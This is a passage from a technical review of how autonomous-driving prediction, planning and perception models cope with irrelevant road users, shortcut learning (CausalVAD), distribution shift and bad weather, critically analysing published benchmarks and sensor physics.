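The opposite error, reacting too little to someone who matters, may be more dangerous. Rahimi and colleagues compared the effect of removing each simulated pedestrian with the effect that six models predicted. For pedestrians with a direct influence, the models' average errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.72, and AutoBots, the model they examined more closely, systematically underestimated the effect. For irrelevant pedestrians, the errors were only 0.024 to 0.049, and they conclude that the models were already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours. This conclusion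 is weak because they defined a pedestrian as irrelevant if the true effect was below 0.02, so a model that ignored everybody would have had a smaller error on these pedestrians than any of the six.

### Newer models and retraining

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletions with two other models, MTR and EDA. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2022 ones because the training data and set-up differ, but both models clearly separate relevant from irrelevant road users better than chance would.

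In another experiment, which did not depend on annotators, they trained a model called QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. For each trained version, they used Shapley values to calculate whether each road user's presence lowered or raised the error. A Shapley value averages the change in error from adding a road user over the possible combinations of the others. Repeated runs of one trained version mostly gave the same results for which road users lowered the error, but results from separately trained versions matched only about as often as random guesses would.

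If training had recovered the causal structure of the traffic, the five versions should have agreed. Some of the disagreement may involve road users with hardly any influence, because the comparison counts only whether a road user helped, not how much. The result is still a problem for a safety case, because evidence that one version relies on the right road users may not apply after the developer retrains the model.

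Jost and colleagues also claim that many road users make predictions worse. QEANet's error was 1.116 metres with no neighbours, 1.053 with all of them and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. However, they identified the helpful ones using the actual future path, which partly explains the lowest figure. For MTR, the same selection reduced the error only from 0.700 to 0.695 metres.

### Attempts to make predictions more stable

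Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users at random during training so that the model would learn not to depend on them. When they dropped stationary ones with a probability of 10%, the average size of the change in error fell from 25.1% to 22.3% of the original error, and the original error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. This needed no labels, since parked cars are easy to find. In a separate experiment, they used the annotators' labels to drop only irrelevant road users, and the change in error fell from 38.0% to 37.0%.

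More training data had a larger effect. The relative change was 37.0% for a model trained on a tenth of the data and 25.1% for the same model trained on all of it. More data therefore made the model less dependent on irrelevant road users, without any method designed for that purpose.

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) adds a network to the prediction model that estimates which road users influence which others and suppresses information from the rest. It reports up to 54% better robustness and up to 29% better performance on a data set other than the one used in training. Both figures are best cases, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate the average improvement.

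Jost and colleagues limited how much information about neighbours could reach the prediction. With this limit, deleting irrelevant road users changed MTR's error by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, and EDA's by 14.8% instead of 17.0%. The effect of deleting relevant ones also fell, from 61.7% to 58.1% for MTR and from 72.7% to 65.6% for EDA. They count both reductions as improvements, but a model should react when a relevant road user disappears. They also acknowledge that the method does not help the models tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

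### ControlledShifts

Deleting most of the traffic is an artificial change. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, mostly use real scenes instead, by dividing an existing data set so that the test scenes differ from the training scenes in a chosen respect. One function describes each scene, for example by a number, and another uses the descriptions to decide which scenes to withhold from training. They applied this to about 45,000 Waymo scenes and held out roughly 15% of them in each of three benchmarks:

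- BackgroundAgents holds out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, according to the CausalAgents labels, and masks those road users in the test.
- EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those in which several road users cross the vehicle's intended path.
- Environments converts each road layout into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most distinct groups. These turned out to be mainly long, straight roads with few crossings.

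The robustness score compares a model's errors with those of a reference. For each error measure, it is

√( (reference error ÷ model error, familiar scenes) × (reference error ÷ model error, held-out scenes) )

Navarro and colleagues average this over five error measures, including minADE and a collision rate. A score above 1 means the model does better than the reference.

The evaluation uses two references because a model that performs poorly everywhere can look robust. The quality score compares each model with an anchor model called Naive, a small network whose only input is the vehicle's own past path, with no map or other road users. The stability score compares each model with the same model trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. The table gives each model's scores, averaged over the three benchmarks, and the rise in minADE from familiar to held-out scenes.

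| Model | Quality | Stability | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | +22.7% | +9.2% | +10.2% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | +30.2% | +23.1% | +18.0% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | +24.3% | +13.5% | +9.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | +35.1% | +14.0% | +25.5% |
| Naive (anchor) | 1.00 | 1.03 | +6.5% | +8.0% | +0.4% |

When the data were split at random, the average rise across the models was only 0.4%. A developer who tests on a random sample of her own recordings would therefore miss nearly all of this loss. The anchor has the best stability but the worst quality, so neither score is enough on its own.

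The combined scores can also hide safety problems, so an assessor would have to ask for the collision figures separately. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. Wayformer has the best quality score, but on the familiar scenes of BackgroundAgents its collision rate was 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for the anchor. Its quality there is about 4.9 on minADE but 0.66 on collisions, and all five measures average 3.1. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's collision rate rose from 5.2% to 6.6% in the held-out scenes, although its minADE rose by less than a tenth.

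Stability partly reflects how difficult the scenes are. The anchor scored 1.19 on Environments, but it has no map and cannot have learned anything about road layouts. Its errors were smaller on both parts of that benchmark than on the random division.

EgoSafeShift and Environments mainly test premise 5, because they contain situations outside the range of the training scenes. BackgroundAgents is meant to test premise 2, but its test scenes are also the busiest. The anchor's error rose by 6.5% in those scenes even though it receives no data on other road users, so part of the other models' drop in performance probably comes from harder driving. The paper also describes this test inconsistently, with the irrelevant road users masked in the method section but crowding the scenes in the appendix.

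The benchmarks provide little evidence on premise 4, that people respond to the same cues in the same way, because all the scenes come from one data set and its cities. They also cannot test premise 3, since the models start from a finished list of road users rather than sensor data. None of the four main models is presented as using causal features, so the results do not show whether such a model would degrade less. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences in stability are unreliable.

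They acknowledge some limits. The scores depend on the anchor, and a good one is hard to choose. An anchor that assumes constant speed would be easier to interpret, but its errors are so large that differences between the other models would mean less. The three benchmarks also leave out many changes, such as moving to another city. They do not cover weather or time of day, which data sets of recorded paths usually omit.

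The Shifts Vehicle Motion Prediction Dataset is an exception. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses its test scenes recorded in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, two cities absent from the training data, and in rain, sleet and snow. But the study measures how well a monitor detects the change, not whether a causal model predicts better after the change.

### Causal methods on new data

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes several causal methods that researchers have applied to motion prediction, including invariant risk minimisation. Another method gives the model an invented history, such as movement in a straight line, treats the resulting prediction as the bias that comes from the surroundings, and subtracts it from the prediction made from the real history. Rahimi and colleagues tested a method of this kind on recordings of pedestrians,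 where its error was 0.53 metres, compared with about 0.52 for ordinary training. On basketball players, the errors were 0.58 and 0.56.

Their own method did better. It used simulated crowds to teach a model which neighbours matter more, while training it to predict the movement of real pedestrians. The error on the real recordings fell from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. With a quarter of the real data, the error was 0.516 metres, about the same as ordinary training with all of it. This is good evidence that causal labels can reduce the amount of real data needed, although pedestrians in open spaces are a simpler case than mixed road traffic.

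Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, tested a causal method on cities it had not seen. Their model divides its internal map features into two halves. During training, it replaces one half with random numbers and learns to make nearly the same prediction as before, so that it relies on the other half. A separate part applies a simple model of vehicle motion, in which position follows from speed and heading:

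dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed and θ is the heading. A network learns how speed and heading change. The equations probably hold everywhere, since a car moves in the direction of its wheels in both Singapore and Pittsburgh.

Zong and colleagues trained their causal method on recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore. Its minADE was 0.897 metres, compared with 1.036 for Wayformer, the best of eight other methods. When they trained on Waymo data from six cities and tested on nuPlan data from four others, the lead was smaller, with a minADE of 0.720 metres against 0.745. The share of scenes in which every predicted path missed the actual endpoint by more than 2 metres was almost equal, at 31.5% and 31.7%. The lead may have shrunk because training data from six cities already gave Wayformer much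 of what the causal method was meant to add.

These tests come closer to what a safety case needs than deleting road users does, because drivers, roads and recording equipment all change at once. They therefore test premise 4 along with the others, but a model's failure doesn't show which premise was false.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from causal features. The error on nuScenes was 1.484 metres with neither the divided map features nor the motion equations, 1.010 with only the divided map features, and 1.031 with only the motion equations. The motion equations therefore helped about as much as the part meant to find stable features. Zong and colleagues describe the half of the map features that the model keeps as "domain-invariant", but training never compares one city with another, so nothing in it identifies which features differ between cities. Limiting a model to half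 of its map features may help for another reason, such as less overfitting.

The result is weaker still because Zong and colleagues chose settings by comparing results on nuScenes, the data set they then used as the unseen test. They chose both the share of map features to keep and the strength of the training penalty this way. They report that keeping 50% of the map features worked best, with an error of 0.853 metres. With 40% the error was 0.999 and with 60% it was 0.972, which would have left only a small lead over Wayformer. The coloured-digit results for invariant risk minimisation had the same problem of settings chosen on the test data.

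## CausalVAD: removing shortcuts from an end-to-end driving model

End-to-end driving models usually learn by imitation. Developers record human drivers and train a network to output what the driver did next. The network can use anything in the recordings that accompanies the driver's action as a shortcut, including effects of the action. Researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions published CausalVAD in March 2026. This training method is meant to remove such shortcuts from a complete driving model, which turns camera images into a planned path.

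### Copying the driver

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of such a shortcut. A network learns when to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives, no one is pressing the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. If the developer covers the dashboard in the training images, the network has to use the pedestrian instead, and it drives well despite having less information.

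They also cite measurements from a realistic driving game. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive, but only one received the car's past positions. That network predicted the driver's actions better on held-out recordings, yet it averaged 6.5 collisions when it drove, compared with 3.4 for the other. The collision counts varied widely, but the network with past positions also had more interventions, 2.9 compared with 1.3.

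Past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing, so a network can learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the road. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the recordings, the previous action came from a person who was watching the road, but in use it comes from the network itself. A car that has stopped at a red light may therefore stay stopped after the light turns green, just because it was stopped a moment earlier.

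De Haan and colleagues trained one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by experiment. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where policies using different subsets disagreed, or let the policies act and compared the results. Both methods collect new evidence, because recordings alone are generally not enough to determine what caused the expert's actions. CausalVAD learns only from recordings, so it must rely on assumptions instead.

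### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data, and the experimenter compares its planned path with the path the human drove. Each new plan starts from the human's recorded position, so errors never accumulate. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, and the next images depend on where it went. Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm towards the kerb every half second. An open-loop test records a small error each time, but in a closed-loop test the car is a metre off course after five seconds.

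The usual open-loop measure is the L2 error, the distance between planned and driven positions, averaged over the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the vehicle's own motion data and a command to go left, right or straight, without camera images. Its error on nuScenes was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the model that CausalVAD modifies, which used the same motion data and its cameras. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and the planner can usually handle it by continuing its current motion.

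VAD detected nothing when given blank images, but its planning error rose only to 0.46 metres. With the images unchanged and the speed reading halved, the error was 3.19 metres. Simulated rain cut the accuracy of VAD's road map from 47.0 to 13.0 points but raised the planning error only to 0.45 metres. A good open-loop result in rain is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle can see in rain.

Open-loop errors also predict closed-loop driving poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between L2 error and closed-loop driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the planner with the lowest L2 error had the second-worst driving score. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues,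 2023) describes low open-loop error combined with poor closed-loop performance as typical of causal confusion.

### The assumed causal graph

VAD combines its camera images into a map of features seen from above. It then uses this map to derive vectors called queries, which represent objects, map elements such as lane lines, the motion of other road users, and the vehicle itself. The planner uses these queries to choose a path.

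*CausalVAD* draws a causal graph over these parts and looks for confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even if neither affects the other. The graph shows confounders in perception, prediction and planning. In perception, pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so the model may use the pushchair to recognise the pedestrian. In prediction, the object and map queries both come from the same feature map, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. In planning, other cars brake mostly at junctions, so the model may learn to slow down at empty junctions and react slowly to a braking car elsewhere.

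The standard correction is called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here S is the scene information, Y is the driving decision and Z is the confounder. do(S = s) means setting S to s, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The adjustment weights each context z by how common it is overall, whereas ordinary prediction weights it by how common it is when S = s.

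Suppose that 20% of the recordings come from junctions. The car ahead brakes in 60% of the junction recordings and 5% of the others. When it brakes, the driver slows down 90% of the time at junctions and 60% elsewhere. When it doesn't, she slows down 70% of the time at junctions and 5% elsewhere. In the pooled recordings, she slows down 82.5% of the time when the car ahead brakes and 11.2% when it doesn't, a difference of 71.3 percentage points. After adjusting for junctions, the figures are 66% and 18%, a difference of 48 points. The rest of the difference arose because braking cars are more common at junctions, where she often slows down anyway.

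The adjusted figure still depends on how often each driving situation occurs. If half of the driving in a new city takes place at junctions, the figure rises from 66% to 75%, even though drivers respond to each situation as before. Adjustment corrects for a confounder within one mix of conditions, so a developer who changes the mix has to recalculate the figure.

### How the network approximates the formula

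Nobody has labelled Z in the driving data, so the method builds a substitute for it and subtracts its influence:

1. A trained VAD model processes the whole training set, and the developers collect its queries for objects, map elements and road users' motion.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar queries. The centres of the groups, 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for motion, form a "confounder dictionary" that represents Z.
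3. The developers add two kinds of module to VAD and train it again from scratch, with the dictionary fixed. One module compares each object or map query with the dictionary, estimates how far the context has biased its classification, and subtracts that bias.
4. The other module works before prediction and again before planning. It estimates which part of a query the dictionary can account for and subtracts some of it. If a car is cutting in from a straight lane, for example, the module should remove the expectation that cars in straight lanes go straight, which makes the sideways movement stand out.

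The additions are cheap. They raise the processing time per image set from 179 to 185 milliseconds.

The supplement to *CausalVAD* describes this as approximating backdoor adjustment, not proving that the model has identified causes. The approximation is loose because the formula requires context weights that do not depend on the current scene, while the modules weight dictionary entries by their similarity to the current query. The supplement also derives the same expression for the adjusted prediction and an ordinary model's output. If both derivations were right, ordinary training would already achieve the adjustment, leaving nothing to subtract.

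The dictionary may not represent contexts. Its sizes match the ten object classes, three map classes and six predicted paths that VAD uses on nuScenes, so a cluster centre could stand for a typical car instead of a typical junction. The training loss is the same as VAD's and has no term that rewards the network for ignoring a shortcut, whereas invariant risk minimisation penalises cues that vary between conditions. The network learns how much to subtract, so it can keep any shortcut that lowers its training error.

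### Results

The fairest comparison is with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD to which the Fudan group added its modules.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, L2 error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes, collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Straight driving, L2 error | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Turns, L2 error | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Speed reading halved, L2 error | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| Speed reading set to zero, L2 error | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
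| Speed reading set to 100 m/s, L2 error | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| NAVSIM score (0–100) | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score (0–100) | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 14.18% | 19.42% |

*CausalVAD* claims the lowest average L2 error of all the methods it compares, but its own table lists a lower error for another model, ORION, at 0.34 metres. CausalVAD's error is still much lower than VAD-tiny's. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher in turns than in straight driving, while CausalVAD's was 25% higher, which fits the claim that CausalVAD relies less on going straight as a default. However, its collision rate in turns was only a third lower than VAD-tiny's, at 0.19% compared with 0.29%. For both models, the overall L2 error is also lower than the error in straight driving and the error in turns, which is impossible if those two groups make up the whole set. Either the figures contain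 a mistake or the researchers calculated them in different ways.

In the speed test, setting the speed reading to zero multiplied the error by about nine in both models. The rise in metres is a better measure of how much each model depends on that reading, because a planner that relied entirely on a zero reading would be wrong by the whole distance the car travelled, however accurate it normally was. CausalVAD's error rose by 4.26 metres and VAD-tiny's by 6.20, so CausalVAD depends less on the speed reading, but still heavily.

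The model should depend on speed to some extent, because the car's present speed is a causal feature. But speed also provides a shortcut, because a falling speed reveals that the driver has already seen a reason to brake. A false speed reading disturbs both uses, so the test cannot separate them. The supplement says that VAD-tiny has no ego-status inputs (the vehicle's own motion data), which seems to contradict a test that falsifies the speed reading. A likely explanation is Li and colleagues' finding that VAD feeds these data into its bird's-eye view even when the planner does not receive them directly.

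The other two benchmarks are more demanding because the group trained CausalVAD only on nuScenes. NAVSIM uses real recordings from another data set. The planner sees one moment and plans four seconds ahead. A short simulation then scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test of 220 routes in a simulator.

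CausalVAD's NAVSIM score is close to the 88.1 of a stronger model, DiffusionDrive. But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, reached 91.1 with a planner that could not see the current traffic. It received its own motion data and impressions of the same place stored from earlier drives. A high NAVSIM score therefore does not show that a planner reacts to other road users, let alone for the right reasons. The score still has some predictive value, since Wang and colleagues found that eight planners ranked similarly on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

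The memory method did much worse on Bench2Drive, so results there are better evidence of how a model reacts to traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that completes 80% of a route and hits one vehicle, which carries a factor of 0.60, scores 48, about the same as CausalVAD's average. CausalVAD completed roughly 43 routes without an infraction, compared with 31 for VAD-tiny. The Fudan group acknowledges that CausalVAD trails models built for closed-loop driving, such as DriveMoE, which scored 74.22 with a success rate of 48.64%. The highest driving score that Wang and colleagues list is 89.15, with a success rate of 70%.

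On Bench2Drive, halving the speed reading lowered CausalVAD's success rate from 19.42% to 15.91% and VAD-tiny's from 14.18% to 9.09%. This is the clearest sign that CausalVAD depends less on speed than VAD-tiny does.

Developers can also deal with a planner's learned shortcuts by replacing the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) fed the perception output of UniAD, another end-to-end model, to sixteen hand-written planners. In a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images, the best one raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, but seven did worse than UniAD's own planner. VAD scored 16.1 in the same simulator.

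### Causal learning or less reliance on one shortcut

The speed results show that CausalVAD weakened a known shortcut, but a developer can do that without causal adjustment. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), which shares two authors with CausalVAD, describes a network with a separate branch that plans from the scene without the vehicle's motion data. It reports much less reliance on those data and better planning on nuScenes.

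The Fudan group ran a more direct test by adding random noise to the queries for road users or map elements. With the strongest noise in the map queries, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres, while CausalVAD's rose only from 0.54 to 0.86. But a planner that ignored the map completely would have shown no rise in error on this test, even though the map matters for driving.

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that methods like CausalVAD have no outside criterion for what counts as a cause. If cyclists in the training data appear only beside green cycle lanes, clustering that data cannot show that the paint is incidental. They use a geometric criterion instead, by which an object can matter if it is near the vehicle's path or on course to hit it. They applied it to SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, in 81 nuScenes frames. On average, relevant road users influenced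 the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but the most influential irrelevant road user in a frame typically moved the plan as much as an average relevant one. Removing the suspect road users changed the L2 error by less than 0.1 metres. L2 error is therefore a poor guide to which objects a planner relies on, and CausalVAD's lower error on nuScenes is not evidence that it relies on the right ones.

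The experiments also barely test the premise about sensors. NAVSIM's recordings probably involve different cameras, but the cities and traffic differ too, so the effect of the cameras is unknown. Bench2Drive's training data cover 23 simulated weather conditions, but CausalVAD's results there are averages over all routes. None of the tests changes only the cameras or isolates heavy fog or snow. The method works on features the network has already extracted, so it cannot detect a pedestrian whom fog has hidden from the cameras.

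The group's best reply is that a method can be useful without proof of causality. The same modules improved turns, driving with false speed readings and performance in two unfamiliar environments. They also reduced the L2 error of SparseDrive from 0.58 to 0.53 metres, and that of a variant from 0.62 to 0.55. Removing one shortcut is unlikely to explain all these gains. The group adds that randomly hiding the speed during training is simpler but also discards useful information, whereas its modules are meant to subtract only what matches a known context. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on both real recordings and a reactive closed-loop simulator, and CausalVAD was tested on both.

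The gains are broad, but a generally better network would also produce broad gains. CausalVAD's object detection improved too, from 27.4 to 30.5 points, whereas removing a shortcut that works in familiar conditions would normally reduce accuracy in those conditions. The researchers varied the size of the dictionary and the clustering algorithm, and the L2 error stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 metres. A more informative control would replace the dictionary with random vectors. If the gains remained, they would not come from adjusting for driving contexts. A closed-loop test could then evaluate the planner at empty junctions and around cars that brake far from any junction, the situations highlighted in its causal graph.

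## Cameras and lidar in fog, glare, rain and snow

A detector may miss a pedestrian in fog because it relied on a cue that the fog changed, such as the bright road surface behind her, even though the image still showed her outline. Causal features can help in this case, because a developer can try to make the model rely on the outline instead. But the fog may also block so much light that the sensor never captures her outline. Causal features cannot help then, because this breaks premise 3 of the causal argument, that the sensors and the network still recover the features from the raw data.

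### The measurement equation

Let Z be the scene, meaning the actual positions, shapes and movements of everything around the vehicle. The sensors deliver

X = g(Z, weather, sensor, noise)

where g is the physical process that turns the scene into pixels or laser returns. The relation between the scene and the outcome, P(Y | Z), can stay the same when fog arrives. But the ADS never observes Z and has to work from X:

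P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X)

This assumes that the readings carry information about Y only through the scene. The first factor is the stable causal relation, and the second depends on how well the readings distinguish scenes.

Suppose that in dense fog a car's sensors give the same readings whether or not a pedestrian is standing 50 metres ahead, and that one is there in 2% of such situations. The best possible estimate is then 2% every time, so the car can brake in all of these situations or in none. A better network or more training data would not change this, but a lower speed would help, because the sensors could detect the pedestrian before the car had to start braking.

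An experimenter can partly distinguish weak sensor signals from detector errors by training a second detector on labelled fog recordings from the same sensors. If the second detector finds pedestrians that the first one missed, the signal was strong enough and the first detector failed to use it. If the second detector also misses them, the signal was probably too weak, although poor training could give the same result.

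### How much light gets through fog

Visibility, V, is the distance at which 5% of the light remains. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses this definition to simulate fog in camera and lidar data. If light weakens exponentially with distance at a rate α, then exp(−αV) = 0.05, so α is about 3/V per metre.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on its way to the object and back. Fog therefore reduces the return from an object at distance R to exp(−2αR), or exp(−6R/V), of its clear-air strength, where α is the fog's extinction coefficient and V is the visibility. For an object 50 metres away in 50-metre visibility, this is exp(−6), or about 0.25%.

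The calculation assumes that the fog is uniform, that it weakens the infrared laser as much as visible light, and that scattered light never rejoins the beam. It also leaves out backscatter, the laser light that droplets reflect back to the sensor. Backscatter can be stronger than the weakened return from an object, and in that case the lidar records a false point in the fog instead of the object behind it.

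Whether 0.25% is enough for detection depends on how strong the return would be in clear air. Suppose a lidar can just detect a certain car at 200 metres in clear air, where the return falls with the square of the distance. In fog with visibility V, its range R for that car satisfies R · exp(3R/V) = 200, which gives about 60 metres in 150-metre visibility and 31 metres in 50-metre visibility. In the denser fog, this lidar doesn't measure the car's shape beyond about 31 metres, even though the shape is still a causal feature there.

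Some of the loss happens in the lidar's own processing. A conventional lidar keeps only the peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a data set of full waveforms, reports that this step discards most object returns in dense fog. Different processing may therefore recover some of these objects, although the real recordings so far cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

A camera receives light that has crossed the fog only once, but the fog also adds scattered daylight. The standard equation, which Mohamed and Huang also use, is

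I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = exp(−αR) is the share of light that gets through. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, let a pedestrian's coat be 0.2 and the wall just behind her 0.5. At 50 metres in 50-metre visibility, t is 0.05, so the difference between coat and wall shrinks from 0.3 to 0.015. That is about 4 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A network trained on fog might still use a difference this small, provided that the camera's noise is smaller.

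Radar works better in fog than cameras or lidar because fog droplets are far smaller than its wavelength of a few millimetres. But it gives a coarser picture.

### Glare, rain and snow

Low sun shining into a camera can push pixels to their maximum value, making everything in that part of the image look equally white. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they depend much less on daylight, though sunlight adds noise to lidar.

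In rain, drops on a camera lens blur parts of the image, and the wet road reflects lights. Raindrops also scatter the lidar's laser pulses, and a wet road can reflect them away from the sensor like a mirror. Snowflakes produce false lidar points, hide objects and weaken the returns. Snow can also cover a lens, or settle on a car and change its shape and reflectivity. Rain and snow affect radar less, but in severe weather it also receives fewer returns.

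These effects combine signal loss with network error. Snow covering half a lens blocks the signal from half the scene, and a network that classifies the white area as a wall adds an avoidable error.

### Stop signs in simulated weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how weather delays the detection of a stop sign. They tested five camera-based detectors, all trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. The tests used the simulator CARLA, where a car approached the sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h).

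The robustness criterion comes from the car's stopping distance in metres:

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here, s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. The group set the limit at 25.55 metres for a dry road. The detectors' average confidence that the sign is there has to reach 0.75 before the car gets that close, and then stay above it. A detector's confidence counts as zero if it is below 0.20.

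The first set of experiments used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction. Combining these settings with an unobstructed sign and three degrees of obstruction gave 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

Many scenarios met the criterion. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the largest effects. YOLOv8's average confidence fell steadily as the fog setting rose from 0 to 67%, with the sign in clear view and at every degree of obstruction. Each average covers 81 combinations of the other settings, so this is the study's best evidence on fog. YOLOv8's results varied most when dense fog was combined with a sun below the horizon.

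The case studies are less informative about weather than they appear. Four of them have the same ambulance parked partly in front of the sign:

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Rain on a cloudy day | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |

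Without the ambulance, the detectors met the criterion in clear weather. The ambulance alone therefore delayed detection by at least 12 metres, and the bad weather added only another 1 to 2.5 metres. The night rain also made detection less stable: confidence rose to 0.68, then fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, before reaching the threshold.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of glare, because its only glare case also altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. That case also placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the group treats as night elsewhere. Average confidence at 25.55 metres was 0.40, the same as for that altered sign under a high sun. With the same altered sign, dense fog and a low sun together reduced average confidence to 0.02, but this case doesn't separate the effect of fog from that of low light.

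The test is too lenient for rain because all the simulations used the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres, while the group's formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. At this speed, the lidar in the fog example above, with its range of 31 metres, would detect the car in time to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one.

The results also don't show why the detectors failed. None of the five had been trained on simulated images, so they may have failed because the fog looked unfamiliar or because too little of the sign was visible. Training one of them on simulated fog would have helped to separate these two explanations. The simulator sets fog as a percentage, so the results don't give the visibility in metres at which detection came too late.

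Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 19 metres, the stopping distance for 25 miles per hour, all five detectors gave the sign a confidence near zero. Because they agreed, a runtime monitor that checks for disagreement between detectors would not have raised an alarm. These drives support the simulated results on obstruction, but they did not test weather, and the group acknowledges that CARLA's weather effects are notably simplified.

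### Real weather and combinations of sensors

K-Radar is one of the few data sets with synchronised camera, lidar and radar recordings from real weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used it to compare ways of combining the three sensors. The table shows several methods' average precision in detecting cars, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many cars a method finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its outline, seen from above, overlaps the real car's outline enough.

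| Method | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow | Change, normal to heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | camera, radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 40.4 | +0.5 |
| CRN with lidar | all three | 71.1 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 | −22.0 |
| 3D-LRF | lidar, radar | 62.1 | 81.8 | 69.9 | 37.7 | 36.0 | −26.1 |
| L4DR | lidar, radar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 53.8 | −23.0 |
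| L4DR with camera | all three | 77.0 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 53.2 | −23.8 |
| L4DR with RAF | all three | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 | −21.6 |

Every method did better in fog than in normal weather. Fog doesn't make cars easier to see, so the foggy recordings must contain easier scenes, perhaps with closer cars or less traffic. The other columns may also mix the effects of weather and scene.

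Comparing methods within one column avoids this problem, because all of them were tested on the same scenes. Adding lidar to CRN raised its score by 31 points in normal weather but only 9 in heavy snow, which is consistent with lidar losing signal in snow. Without lidar, CRN scored about the same in both conditions, but its score was already low in normal weather.

Park and colleagues also sorted the recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather had blocked. With a clear image, adding the camera raised L4DR's score from 77.0 to 81.5. When the whole image was blocked, adding the camera lowered L4DR's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and 3D-LRF's from 38.8 to 25.4.

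This second effect is a failure to use the available signal. The method that used only lidar and radar did better than the one that also used the camera, although the lidar and radar data were the same in both. The network had not learned to disregard a useless image. Having different types of sensors therefore does not by itself make a vehicle more robust, since the software also has to identify which ones are reliable.

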